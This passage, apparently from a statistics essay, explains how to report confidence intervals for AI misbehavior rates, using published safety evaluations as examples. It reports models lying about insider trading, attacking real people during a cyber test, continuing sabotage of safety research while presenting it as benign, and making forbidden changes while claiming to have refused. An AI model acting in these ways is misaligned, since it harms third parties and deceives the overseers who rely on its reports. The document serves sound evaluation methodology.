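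*ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, uses Wilson intervals and states that they assume independent transcripts and may be too narrow when many test cases come from the same template. Readers would still need the number of templates to correct the interval.

The table compares these two with four other studies of misbehavior.

| Study | Interval | Treatment of shared scenarios |
|---|---|---|
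| Khurdi | Clopper-Pearson | Separate interval for each model and task |
| *ASSERT* | Wilson | No correction, but a warning |
| *Fig* | Bootstrap | Resamples whole scenarios |
| *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* | Bootstrap | Resamples whole competitions |
| *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* | Wilson, for some rates | Uses the number of prompts as the sample size |
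| *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* | Clopper-Pearson for a zero count | Counts scenarios instead of runs |

These six studies all report intervals, but they aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often papers report one. They illustrate why a report should name the method used to calculate its interval and state whether the interval accounts for the choice of scenarios.

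### Are there good reasons to leave the interval out?

Researchers don't need to report an interval if they only want to show that a behavior is possible. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study in which a model managing a stock portfolio received an insider tip and sometimes lied to its manager about using it. The study's researchers called this an existence proof and said they did not aim to draw conclusions about how likely the behavior was in practice.

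A paper needs an interval once it claims that a behavior is frequent. Summerfield and colleagues quote the abstract of another study, according to which several models "readily engage in such behaviours". "Readily" is a claim about frequency, and so is a chart that ranks models by percentage. A paper that claims only that a behavior occurs should still report the number of attempts. One misbehaving run in 10 gives a lower Clopper-Pearson limit of 0.25%, while one in 10,000 gives a limit a thousand times lower.

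Summerfield and colleagues are less willing to accept single cases. They compare them to a tennis player calling an opponent's good serve out, which could be cheating or a mistake, and we can tell which only if it happens repeatedly. They are right that one run can't establish a stable tendency. But rare and apparently random misbehavior still needs a rate, because the randomness is part of the product customers use. If an agent deletes a customer's records once in a thousand runs, that customer loses the records whether or not the agent has a stable tendency to delete them.

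Intervals are useful to people who worry about worst cases, because the upper limit shows how high the rate could be. Such people sometimes defend anecdotes by saying that averages don't matter or that the stakes are too high to wait for strong evidence, but both arguments are reasons to report an interval. If a model misbehaved in 2 of 50 runs, a cautious reader can act as if the rate were 13.5%, the upper end of the Wilson interval. Other readers can then see how much of the alarm comes from the data and how much from caution.

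Summerfield and colleagues concede that models change every few months, that adding every possible control condition could delay a study until it no longer matters, and that researchers should sometimes publish cursory reports early. Speed is a better excuse for omitting control conditions or extra runs, which take time, than for omitting an interval, which takes one line of code to compute when the runs are independent.

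Cost is the most common reason for omitting intervals in papers on agents. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which is about improving agent benchmarks, answers "No" to the question on error bars in its conference checklist and cites the cost of running the models more times. High costs explain why samples are small, but an interval is more important when the sample is small. Calculating one also doesn't require repeated runs. A single run on each of many tasks is enough for an interval around the average for tasks of that kind, although it can't separate differences between tasks from randomness in the runs. *FlyAOC* reports intervals that account for the choice of genes, and it warns readers not to interpret them as variation between repeated runs.

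Other teams repeat their runs but publish only the average. Khurdi gives the example of EnterpriseOps-Gym, the test environment that supplied the simulated company for the damage study. Its main score is the average of three runs, "to reduce variance". Averaging three independent runs cuts the part of the standard error due to run-to-run randomness by 42%, but readers can't see how much error remains. *A Matter of TASTE* also reports the share of tasks that an agent completes on every attempt out of several, which captures variation between attempts, according to its checklist answer. But that share is estimated from a limited number of tasks, so it needs an interval too.

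Finally, *FlyAOC* notes that papers on influential agent benchmarks tend to emphasize large gaps between models. A gap as large as 45 misbehaving runs in 50 versus 2 in 50 is clear without an interval, but that doesn't justify omitting intervals from a whole table, where other gaps may be small.

Apart from the existence proof and the very large gap, these reasons can justify having few runs or no control group, but not hiding how uncertain the result is.

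### What does reporting guidance require?

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has authors complete a checklist that covers error bars. Under its guidelines, which *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) reproduces, authors should answer "Yes" if the experiments behind their main claims have error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. They should also explain how they calculated the error bars, what they assumed and which sources of variation the bars include. The last requirement comes close to covering clustering, because authors have to decide whether the bars include only variation between runs or also variation from the choice of scenarios.

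The guidelines also warn against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates. The Wald interval for 2 misbehaving runs in 50 does this, since it starts at −1.4%. But authors can answer "No" and give a reason, as *A Matter of TASTE* did, so the checklist makes omissions visible but doesn't prevent them.

Government bodies that test AI have gone further. In the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, members of an international network for AI measurement propose that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals. For a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, they give a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. They don't name the method, but these are the Wilson limits. (The Wald interval would be 76% to 90%.)

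The guidance's explanation of the interval is less reliable than its arithmetic. It describes the interval as the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the evaluation with similar questions. But a second score has its own random error, so it would fall inside the first interval only about five times in six. The guidance also compares models by checking whether their intervals overlap. Greenland and colleagues showed that this shortcut is unreliable, although it gives the right answer in the guidance's example of 83 against 87 correct answers. The guidance doesn't mention clustering, which matters a great deal when the 100 questions come from ten templates.

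Reuel and colleagues organize reporting into five stages, from the design of an evaluation to its publication. They fill in as much as they can automatically from existing databases because, they argue, forms that evaluators must complete by hand have never been widely adopted. The system then checks each result for reproducibility, completeness, source and comparability. None of these checks measures sampling error, and automatic collection can't recover a count that the developer never published.

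Kaur's template is the most demanding. It applies to tests that found no harmful output and has 22 fields for each model and type of harm. The fields include k, n, the details needed to judge clustering, and upper limits calculated with and without adjusting for clustering.

Kaur says developers already hold all the data that the template requires. They do have the counts, but two other fields are for the test procedure's success rates against unsafe and acceptable models, which are hard to measure. If Reuel and colleagues are right about forms, few developers will fill in all 22 fields, and it would be a pity if the difficult ones discouraged them from publishing k and n.

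### A model sentence

A paper can report most of what a reader needs in one sentence that gives the number of misbehaving runs, the total number of runs, how the runs were spread over scenarios, the interval, its confidence level and method, and what the interval applies to. The surrounding text can give the definition of misbehavior, the model version and settings such as temperature, and an appendix can list the counts for each scenario.

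For a single scenario, the sentence can be short:

> In this scenario, the model misbehaved in 2 of 50 independent runs (4%; 95% Wilson interval 1.1% to 13.5%).

If no run misbehaved, an upper limit replaces the interval:

> In this scenario, the model misbehaved in none of 50 independent runs (one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit 5.8%).

For the earlier example of ten scenarios with ten runs each, it has to be longer:

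> The model misbehaved in 12 of 100 runs (12%), with 10 runs in each of 10 scenarios. The 95% interval for scenarios of this kind is 3% to 40%, using a Wilson interval with the effective sample size and a t correction for the small number of scenarios.

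## What happens to published figures when intervals are added?

Two sets of results that AISI published in 2026 show how much adding an interval can change what readers can conclude from a figure. One comes from its July cybersecurity exercise and the other from a test of whether models would sabotage safety research.

### The July 2026 cyber test

In the cyber test, 10 of 122 runs contained unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4%. This interval would be fair if every run had the same chance of containing such actions, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that one of the seven models, Mythos 5, was responsible for nine of the ten runs.

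| Models | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 10 of 122 (8.2%) | 4.5% to 14.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (20.9%) | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (2.9%) | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| The other five | 0 of 44 | 0% to 8.0% |

If all 122 runs had been equally likely to go wrong, Mythos 5 would have accounted for at least nine of the ten bad runs in only about one of every 3,000 experiments. The pooled rate also depends on how AISI divided its runs among the models. If AISI had run Mythos 5 twice as many times and each model's own rate had stayed the same, the pooled rate would have been 11.5%. The last row of the table has a similar problem, because it covers five models with only about nine runs each. For a model with nine clean runs, the one-sided upper limit on its rate is still 28%.

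AISI also counted 19 separate actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Dividing those 17 actions by 43 runs gives 40%, nearly twice the share of runs in which Mythos 5 misbehaved. The Wilson formula gives an interval of 26% to 54% for 17 in 43, but this interval is meaningless because one run can contain several actions. AISI warns that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity.

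### Comparing two rates

The intervals for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overlap between 11.4% and 14.5%, but this doesn't settle whether the models differ. Suppose two rates have the same standard error, s. Their 95% intervals overlap until the rates are 2 × 1.96 × s = 3.92s apart. The standard error of the difference is only √2 × s, because the two errors are independent and often partly cancel. A direct test can therefore detect a difference once the gap reaches 1.96 × √2 × s = 2.77s. If the gap is between 2.77s and 3.92s, the difference is statistically significant even though the intervals overlap.

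The statistician Robert Newcombe published a convenient interval for the difference in 1998. It combines the two Wilson intervals. If the observed rates are p̂₁ and p̂₂, with Wilson limits l₁ to u₁ and l₂ to u₂, the limits for the difference are

lower = p̂₁ − p̂₂ − √[(p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p̂₂)²]

upper = p̂₁ − p̂₂ + √[(u₁ − p̂₁)² + (p̂₂ − l₂)²]

The true difference is smaller than the observed one if the true first rate is lower than observed or the true second rate is higher. The lower limit for the difference therefore uses the distance from the first rate down to its lower limit and the distance from the second rate up to its upper limit. The method adds the squares of these distances, rather than the distances themselves, because both errors are unlikely to be large at once.

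The observed difference between the two models is 18.1 percentage points. Mythos 5's lower limit is 9.5 points below its observed rate, and GPT-5.6 Sol's upper limit is 11.7 points above its own. The square root of 9.5² + 11.7² is 15.1, so the lower limit for the difference is 18.1 − 15.1, or 3 points. The upper limit is 33 points. The interval excludes zero, which suggests a real difference, though perhaps a small one.

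Fisher's exact test asks how surprising the split would be if the model made no difference. The ten misbehaving runs would then be a random draw from the two models' 78 runs, and the chance that exactly nine belong to Mythos 5 is

C(43, 9) × C(35, 1) / C(78, 10) = 1.6%

The chance that all ten do is 0.15%. A two-sided test also counts splits in the other direction that are at least as unlikely. Here those are zero or one run by Mythos 5, which add 0.26%. The P value is 2.0%.

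Both calculations assume independent runs, but in this exercise later agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. If two of Mythos 5's nine runs had gone wrong only because of those accounts, counting them as clean would raise the P value to 7%.

The two models may also have been tested under different conditions. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that AISI does not present the figures as a comparison of the models, and that its report doesn't establish that the conditions matched. The exercise used two simulated networks, and some runs had a faulty prompt. If a larger share of Mythos 5's runs had the faulty prompt, part of the gap comes from the prompt, and an interval for the difference can't correct for that.

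### Replaying the worst run

Giving every model the same starting point removes that problem. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the most serious run from a summary of the agent's earlier work, just before a harmful step. A simulator without internet access answered the agent's commands. The researchers added as many as 16 clarifications to the summary, such as that the target was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and then checked whether the model carried on.

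Mythos 5 carried on in all 25 runs that had all 16 clarifications, which gives a Wilson interval of 87% to 100%. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it carried on in 3 of 25 runs, with an interval of 4% to 30%. The difference is 88 percentage points, with a Newcombe interval of 66 to 96, so 25 runs per condition are enough to show that the instruction had a large effect but too few to show how often it fails. All 50 runs continue the same incident, so these intervals don't apply to other situations.

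The replays also show that a pooled rate can mislead even when the sample is large. Ten models had 225 runs each, and in 42% of the 2,250 runs the model continued the attack or prepared to. Treating the runs as independent gives a narrow interval of 40% to 44%, which doesn't reflect the differences between models. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, while Mythos 5 still continued it in every run with all the clarifications in place.

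In Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript, against 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The article gives no run totals, so 83% could mean 5 of 6 runs (an interval of 44% to 97%) or 83 of 100 (74% to 89%). If every model had the same number of runs, there must have been at least 23 per model to produce both 83% and 13%. Even with 23 runs each, the intervals would be 63% to 93% for Mythos 5 and 5% to 32% for the model at 13%, so the conclusion that they differ is safe.

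### The sabotage evaluation

AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* expands the institute's earlier search for sabotage. Four Anthropic models acted as research agents inside an AI company in 297 scenarios, which varied the purpose of the research, its method and whether it threatened the model's continued operation. AISI again found no unprompted sabotage.

With no sabotage in 297 scenarios, the one-sided 95% upper limit on a model's sabotage rate would be 1.0%, provided the model faced all 297 and they were a random sample of such scenarios. The rule of three gives the same figure. The limit doesn't depend on how many times AISI ran each scenario. Pooling the four models would give 0 in 1,188 and a limit of 0.25%, but that limit would apply only to their average rate, and only if their results were independent. The 1.0% limit may be too low, because scenarios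 that combine the same few motives and methods are related. If the 297 were variations on 30 basic situations, the cautious limit would be 9.5%.

AISI also tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. A separate model wrote realistic histories of an agent sabotaging its work, and AISI cut them off at various points and gave them to the tested model as its own past actions. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. AISI's online summary gives these rates without denominators or intervals and refers readers to a full report. The next table shows what the rates would mean for three possible numbers of independent runs per model, with Wilson intervals in the first four rows.

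| | 100 runs each | 300 runs each | 1,000 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7% | 3.4% to 13.7% | 4.6% to 10.5% | 5.6% to 8.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6, 4% | 1.6% to 9.8% | 2.3% to 6.9% | 3.0% to 5.4% |
| Opus 4.6, 3% | 1.0% to 8.5% | 1.6% to 5.6% | 2.1% to 4.3% |
| Opus 4.7, 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 1.3% | 0% to 0.4% |
| Mythos Preview minus Opus 4.6 | −2.5 to 11.0 points | 0.5 to 7.7 points | 2.1 to 6.0 points |
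| Mythos Preview divided by Opus 4.6 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 1.1 to 5.0 | 1.5 to 3.5 |

With 100 runs each, 7 misbehaving runs for Mythos Preview and 3 for Opus 4.6 are weak evidence of a difference. The Newcombe interval for the difference includes zero, and Fisher's test gives a P value of 33%, meaning that two equally prone models would split ten misbehaving runs at least this unevenly about a third of the time. Opus 4.7, with no misbehaving runs, would not differ clearly from Opus 4.6 either (P = 25%), although it would from Mythos Preview (P = 1.4%). With 300 runs each at the same rates, the intervals for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 still overlap, but the interval for the difference excludes zero and the P value is about 4%.

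The last row matters because AISI describes Mythos Preview's rate as roughly twice that of Opus 4.6, which is a claim about a ratio. The usual interval for a ratio works on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is

SE = √(1/k₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/k₂ − 1/n₂)

For 7 and 3 in 100, the standard error of the log ratio is 0.68. The limits of the 95% interval are the observed ratio, 2.3, divided and multiplied by e^(1.96 × 0.68), or about 3.8. The smaller count contributes most of the error, so the ratio is uncertain mainly because Opus 4.6 misbehaved so rarely. Rounding adds a little more uncertainty, since rates that round to 7% and 3% can have a ratio anywhere from 1.9 to 3.

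Another figure helps estimate the missing denominators. AISI measured how often the models reasoned about sabotage but presented their work as benign, counting only cases where the earlier history included such reasoning and the model continued the sabotage. The share was 65% for Mythos Preview and 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A share that rounds to 8% requires at least 12 cases, and one that rounds to 5% requires at least 19. For Opus and Sonnet, these cases come from the 3% or 4% of runs in which the model continued the sabotage. If all the percentages are plain proportions, each of these two models had at least about 270 runs.

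That makes the middle column of the table more plausible than the first, but only if the runs were independent. Several runs may have started from different points in the same history, which would make their results similar. With 300 runs and a design effect of 3, the effective sample size is back to 100, and the evidence that Mythos Preview is worse than Opus 4.6 is weak again. Readers therefore need the number of distinct histories as well as the number of runs.

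### Paired comparisons on shared scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues also built a larger test in response to the July incident. They ran each of eight models two to five times on each of 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. The rates below are for the most serious stage of unsanctioned conduct. The first interval treats all runs as independent. The second uses the number of scenarios as the sample size, which is the cautious choice for a claim about scenarios of this kind.

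| Model | Runs | Reported rate | All runs independent | 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | 56% to 64% | 50% to 69% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 27% to 37% | 24% to 42% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | 5.0% to 12.6% | 4.1% to 15.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 5.1% to 9.6% | 3.4% to 13.7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | 0.4% to 2.3% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | 0.06% to 1.9% | 0.02% to 4.3% |
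| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | 0% to 0.8% | 0% to 3.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | 0% to 1.3% | 0% to 3.7% |

Mythos 5 is clearly the worst on this test. Even with only 100 observations per model, the Newcombe interval for the difference between it and GPT-6 Astra is 14 to 40 percentage points. But there is no basis for ranking Opus 4.8 above or below GPT-5.6 Sol, especially because 153 of Opus 4.8's 200 runs filled the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once) and ended early.

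The comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with Opus 5 is less clear. Suppose for simplicity that each scenario counts once, and that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 7 of the 100 and Opus 5 in 1. Fisher's test gives a P value of 6.5%, but it treats the two sets of scenarios as unrelated. McNemar's test is more suitable because both models faced the same scenarios. It uses only the scenarios in which one model misbehaved and the other didn't. If the models were equally prone to misbehave, each would be equally likely to be the one that misbehaved in any of those scenarios.

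If Opus 5's one bad scenario was also among GPT-5.6 Sol's seven, the models differed in six scenarios, and GPT-5.6 Sol was worse in all six. The P value is then 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%. If Opus 5 misbehaved in a different scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol was worse in seven of the eight scenarios where they differed, and the P value is 7.0%. The totals are the same in both cases, so a paired comparison requires the results for each scenario.

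Five differences in the same direction would give a P value of 6.3%, so the exact version of this test needs at least six to reach the 5% threshold. That is hard to meet when misbehavior is rare, because two models that each misbehave in one or two of 50 shared scenarios can differ in at most four.

When each scenario has several runs, a simple test takes the difference between the two models' rates in each scenario, flips the signs of these differences at random many times, and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. In the earlier example, two models had rates of 12% and 6% on ten shared scenarios, but their rates differed in only two of them, both times in the same direction. With random signs, those two differences would have the same direction half the time, so the average would be at least as far from zero half the time. The 100 runs per model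 therefore make the gap look better supported than it is, at least as a claim about scenarios in general.

A chart of eight models also allows 28 pairwise comparisons. If all eight were equally prone to misbehave, tests at the 5% level would still find one or two significant differences on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, here to about 0.2%. Evaluators who care about one particular comparison, such as a new model against its predecessor, can avoid this correction by specifying the comparison before they see the results.

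### How many runs does a comparison need?

A test's power is the probability that it will detect a true difference of a given size. Kaur calculated the power of eight existing test suites, assuming that an older model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and a newer one to 0.5%. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, the power is 22.6%, so an evaluator would miss the halving more than three times out of four. Across the eight suites, power ranged from 14.9% with 250 prompts to 59.3% with 2,100.

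For the usual target of 80% power, Kaur puts the requirement at 3,679 prompts per model for a one-sided test at the 5% level and 4,670 for a two-sided one. The standard formula for independent runs reproduces both figures:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z_α is 1.645 for the one-sided test or 1.96 for the two-sided test, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, detecting a small gap takes a very large number of runs. The next table applies the two-sided formula to other rates.

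| True rates | Runs needed per model |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 7% and 3% | about 460 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 |
| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | about 47,000 |

With 50 runs per model, a team has a good chance of detecting a difference from a model with a true rate of 2% only if the other model's true rate is about 20% or higher. When runs share scenarios, the number of runs needed is multiplied by the design effect, although pairing the two models' runs by scenario can offset some of the increase.

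Kaur stresses that comparing two models is harder than showing that one model's rate is low. Finding no misbehavior on 299 independent prompts is good evidence of a rate below 1%, but showing that a new model has half the rate of an old one takes about twelve times as many prompts for each model.

Low power also inflates the differences that reach statistical significance. With 520 prompts per model and true rates of 1% and 0.5%, the observed gap must be at least about 0.9 percentage points to pass a one-sided test, nearly twice the true gap of 0.5. If developers publish only the improvements that pass, most of the published improvements will be exaggerated. An interval for the difference makes this easier to spot, because the interval for a gap that barely passes reaches almost to zero.

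## Which errors does the interval leave out?

The intervals so far assume that the count of misbehaving runs is correct. They account for chance differences between runs and, with the right method, between scenarios, but not for the judge's mistakes. When misbehavior is rare, those mistakes can affect the measured rate more than the chance differences do.

### How a judge inflates a low rate

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, and the judge catches 90% of misbehaving runs (its sensitivity) and clears 98% of clean ones (its specificity). In 1,000 runs, it will flag about 9 of the 10 misbehaving runs and about 20 of the 990 clean ones. The reported rate is 2.9%, and about two thirds of the flags are false.

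The Wilson interval for 29 flags in 1,000 runs is 2.0% to 4.1%, which excludes the true rate. More runs make this worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong rate. With 10,000 runs, it is 2.6% to 3.2%.

At high rates, the same judge would underestimate the rate, because misses would outnumber false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge's raw score is too high below some crossover rate and too low above it. For this judge the crossover is 16.7%, so its raw score is too high for nearly every rate that a safety evaluator hopes to find.

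*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes false positives at MagicSchool, an education company that uses 21 automatic judges. Once real failures became rare, even a 1% false-positive rate was enough for false alarms to far outnumber them and overwhelm the analysts reviewing the flags. OpenAI traced one poor score in its GPT-5.5 system card to requests to translate disallowed text, which don't violate its policies.

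Developers often describe a judge by its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, but precision doesn't carry over from one model to another. According to the think tank AEI, OpenAI reported deceptive reasoning in 4.8% of responses from its o3 model and 2.1% from GPT-5-thinking in 2025, using a monitor with 81% precision and 84% sensitivity. If that precision was measured on o3's responses, the monitor wrongly flags about 1% of honest responses. Only 55% of its flags on GPT-5-thinking would then be correct, and the model's true rate of deceptive reasoning would be about 1.4%.

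### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Evaluators can correct the raw rate if they know how often the judge errs. Rogan and Gladen worked out the correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Flags come from misbehaving runs that the judge catches and clean runs that it gets wrong:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

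Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.0088/0.88, which is 1%.

In practice, evaluators have to estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set of runs that people have also checked, and this adds uncertainty. Write r for the flagged rate in n test runs, p for the corrected rate, a for the sensitivity estimated from m₁ misbehaving runs, and b for the specificity estimated from m₀ clean ones. The standard error is

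SE = √[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + p² × a(1 − a)/m₁]/(a + b − 1)

Suppose the calibration set has 100 clean runs, of which the judge wrongly flagged 2, and 50 misbehaving runs, of which it caught 45. If the judge then flags 29 of 1,000 test runs, the corrected misbehavior rate is 1.0%, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. The standard error would be only 0.6 points if the judge's error rates were known exactly. Almost 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, and reducing that part to match the variance from the test runs would take about 680 hand-checked clean runs instead of 100. Uncertainty in the sensitivity adds almost nothing because its term is multiplied by the square of the misbehavior rate, which is about 0.0001 here.

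Lee and colleagues add a few invented results to each count, much as Agresti and Coull did, and cut the interval off at 0% and 100%. Their formula gives 0% to 4.0% for this example. The correction leaves the upper limit about the same but lowers the lower limit from 2.0% to zero, so we can no longer conclude from the 29 flags that the model misbehaves at all. They recommend checking about ten runs of each kind first, then dividing the remaining labels to make the interval as short as possible. For rare misbehavior, most of these labels should go to clean runs.

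The corrected rate can be very uncertain, as a medical example shows. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The test was checked on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

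The corrected rate can also be negative if the judge flags a smaller share of runs than its estimated false-positive rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating specificity on one dataset, and three of its four corrected rates there fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero, which is sensible as long as nobody treats the zero as a finding. That study's judge wrongly flagged 3 of 94 negative cases, so its false-positive rate could be anywhere from 1.1% to 9.0%. The study's bootstrap accounts for this uncertainty by also redrawing the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time.

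When only a few transcripts are flagged, reading all of them is better than any formula. In the example, someone who read the 29 flagged transcripts would confirm about 9. The Wilson interval for 9 in 1,000 is 0.5% to 1.7%, and dividing by the 90% sensitivity to allow for misses gives 0.5% to 1.9%. This is less than half as wide as the corrected interval.

Reading the flagged transcripts doesn't reveal misbehavior that the judge missed, though. If a judge flags none of 50 runs and never raises false alarms, the one-sided upper limit rises from 5.8% to 6.5% if the judge's sensitivity is 90%, and to 11.6% if it is 50%. Sensitivity is hard to measure for rare behaviors. If 1% of runs misbehave, 100 randomly chosen transcripts would contain only about one misbehaving run. Evaluators can test the judge on artificial examples, but those may be easier to detect than real ones.

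### One judge, two models

Using the same judge error rates for several models reduces the number of labels needed. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid when the judge's verdict depends only on whether the run was truly misbehavior, even if the models misbehave at different rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that condition on biology questions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.18 when a judge marked one model's answers and 0.53 when it marked another's. Sharing error rates between models could make the worse model look better with apparent confidence.

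The condition can fail for misbehavior too. In Khurdi's damage tests, one model family made the forbidden change while saying that it had refused. A judge reading the transcript would score those runs as safe, although the database showed the damage. The judge's sensitivity would therefore be much lower for that family than for a model that describes what it did. Khurdi avoided this problem by scoring the runs without a language model, which is the best solution when misbehavior leaves a record that a program can check.

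### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference doesn't assume fixed error rates. People label a random sample of the runs being evaluated, and the judge scores all of them. Fiedler writes a refined version of the method as

rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the other runs − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose people label 100 of the 1,000 runs and find one misbehaving. The judge flagged 4% of those 100 runs but only 25 of the other 900, or 2.8%. The labeled sample probably contains slightly more misbehavior than the rest, so the method lowers the human estimate of 1% by the difference between the two flag rates, multiplied by a weight λ. This weight is close to 1 for an accurate judge and 0 for a useless one. With λ = 0.3, which suits this judge, the estimate is about 0.6%.

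Arawjo's evalstats, a Python toolkit described in September 2026, applies this method to intervals and nine common hypothesis tests. It measures what the judge contributes by the number of human labels that would give the same precision:

effective labels = L/[1 − ρ²(1 − L/n)]

where L is the number of human labels, n is the total number of runs and ρ is the correlation between the human's and the judge's verdicts. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using.

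The judge in the example is right about 98% of runs, but its ρ² is only 0.27 when the true rate is 1%. Adding it to 100 human labels helps about as much as 33 more human labels would. At a true rate of 20%, the same judge would have a ρ² of 0.79 and help about as much as 240 more labels. A judge that does very well on a balanced set of examples can therefore add little when misbehavior is rare.

Arawjo simulated 2,046 scenarios per test in which the groups did not differ. The corrected tests' false-positive rates stayed close to the intended 5%. Tests on raw yes-or-no verdicts gave false positives about 37% of the time when Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81. Researchers usually call that level of agreement "almost perfect".

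In a demonstration, six language models scored 860 real student essays and agreed well with human raters. The models' average scores differed significantly between essay topics (P = 0.0002), but the human scores for all the essays did not (P = 0.47). The corrected test, which used 30 human labels per topic, also found no significant difference (P = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random choices of which essays to label, the corrected test found a significant difference in only 5% of them.

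These results are persuasive for ordinary scores, but the method is harder to apply to rare misbehavior. Arawjo suggests at least 30 human labels per condition. If 1% of runs misbehave, a random sample of 30 has a 74% chance of including no misbehaving run, in which case the labels can't show whether the judge would catch one. Another problem is that the method treats a judge as perfect if it agrees with every label. To fix this, Arawjo suggests adding one invented miss and one invented false alarm.

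The labels must come from a random sample of all runs, not just flagged ones, and evaluators must not use the same labels to improve the judge's instructions. The toolkit's main function can't yet apply this correction when the same item is run repeatedly, as in many propensity evaluations.

### Stopping when the result looks right

A team that stops at the first misbehavior, in run N, breaks the binomial model's assumption of a fixed number of runs and reports a rate of 1/N. If the true rate is p, the average reported rate is

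p × ln(1/p)/(1 − p)

which is about 16% for a true rate of 5%. The first misbehavior comes at run 20 on average, but one team in twenty sees it in the very first run and reports 100%.

The Wilson interval contains the true rate in only about 85% of these experiments, mostly because the whole interval lies above the true rate when misbehavior appears within three runs. The Clopper-Pearson interval still works because its lower limit depends on the chance of at least one misbehavior in N runs, which is also the chance that such a team would have stopped by run N.

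Stopping as soon as the result is good enough is more dangerous. Suppose a developer needs a one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit below 5%. That takes 59 runs if none misbehave, 93 if one does and 124 if two do. A developer who starts with 59 runs, and extends the test to 93 and then 124 if the limit is still too high, will pass a model with a true misbehavior rate of exactly 5% about 9.3% of the time, compared with 4.8% if the test always ends at 59 runs.

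Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids this. Khurdi did so and also wrote down beforehand what each claim would require. Following these rules, Khurdi demoted an initially favored finding and labeled one estimate "underpowered" because it used five model-task pairs instead of the required eight.

A team that wants to look at the results early can most simply divide the allowed error among the planned looks. With three looks, each gets 1.7% instead of 5%, and ruling out a 5% misbehavior rate at the first look takes 80 clean runs instead of 59. Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s allows a look after every run. To choose between rates of 5% and 1%, for example, the evaluator multiplies a likelihood ratio by 5 for each misbehaving run and by 0.95/0.99 for each clean one. For error rates of about 5%, testing stops in favor of the 5% rate when the ratio reaches 19, and in favor of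 the 1% rate when it falls to 1/19. Without any misbehavior, the ratio falls to 1/19 after 72 runs, and each misbehaving run adds about 39 clean runs to that number. The test controls errors in choosing between the two rates, but the observed rate when it stops is still a biased estimate.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), from AISI, presents a different rule, under which testing stops once a credible interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points. The justification is that a Bayesian calculation depends only on the prior and the data, not on why testing stopped. In nine tests with about 2,000 planned trials each, the rule would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97% while changing the scores very little.

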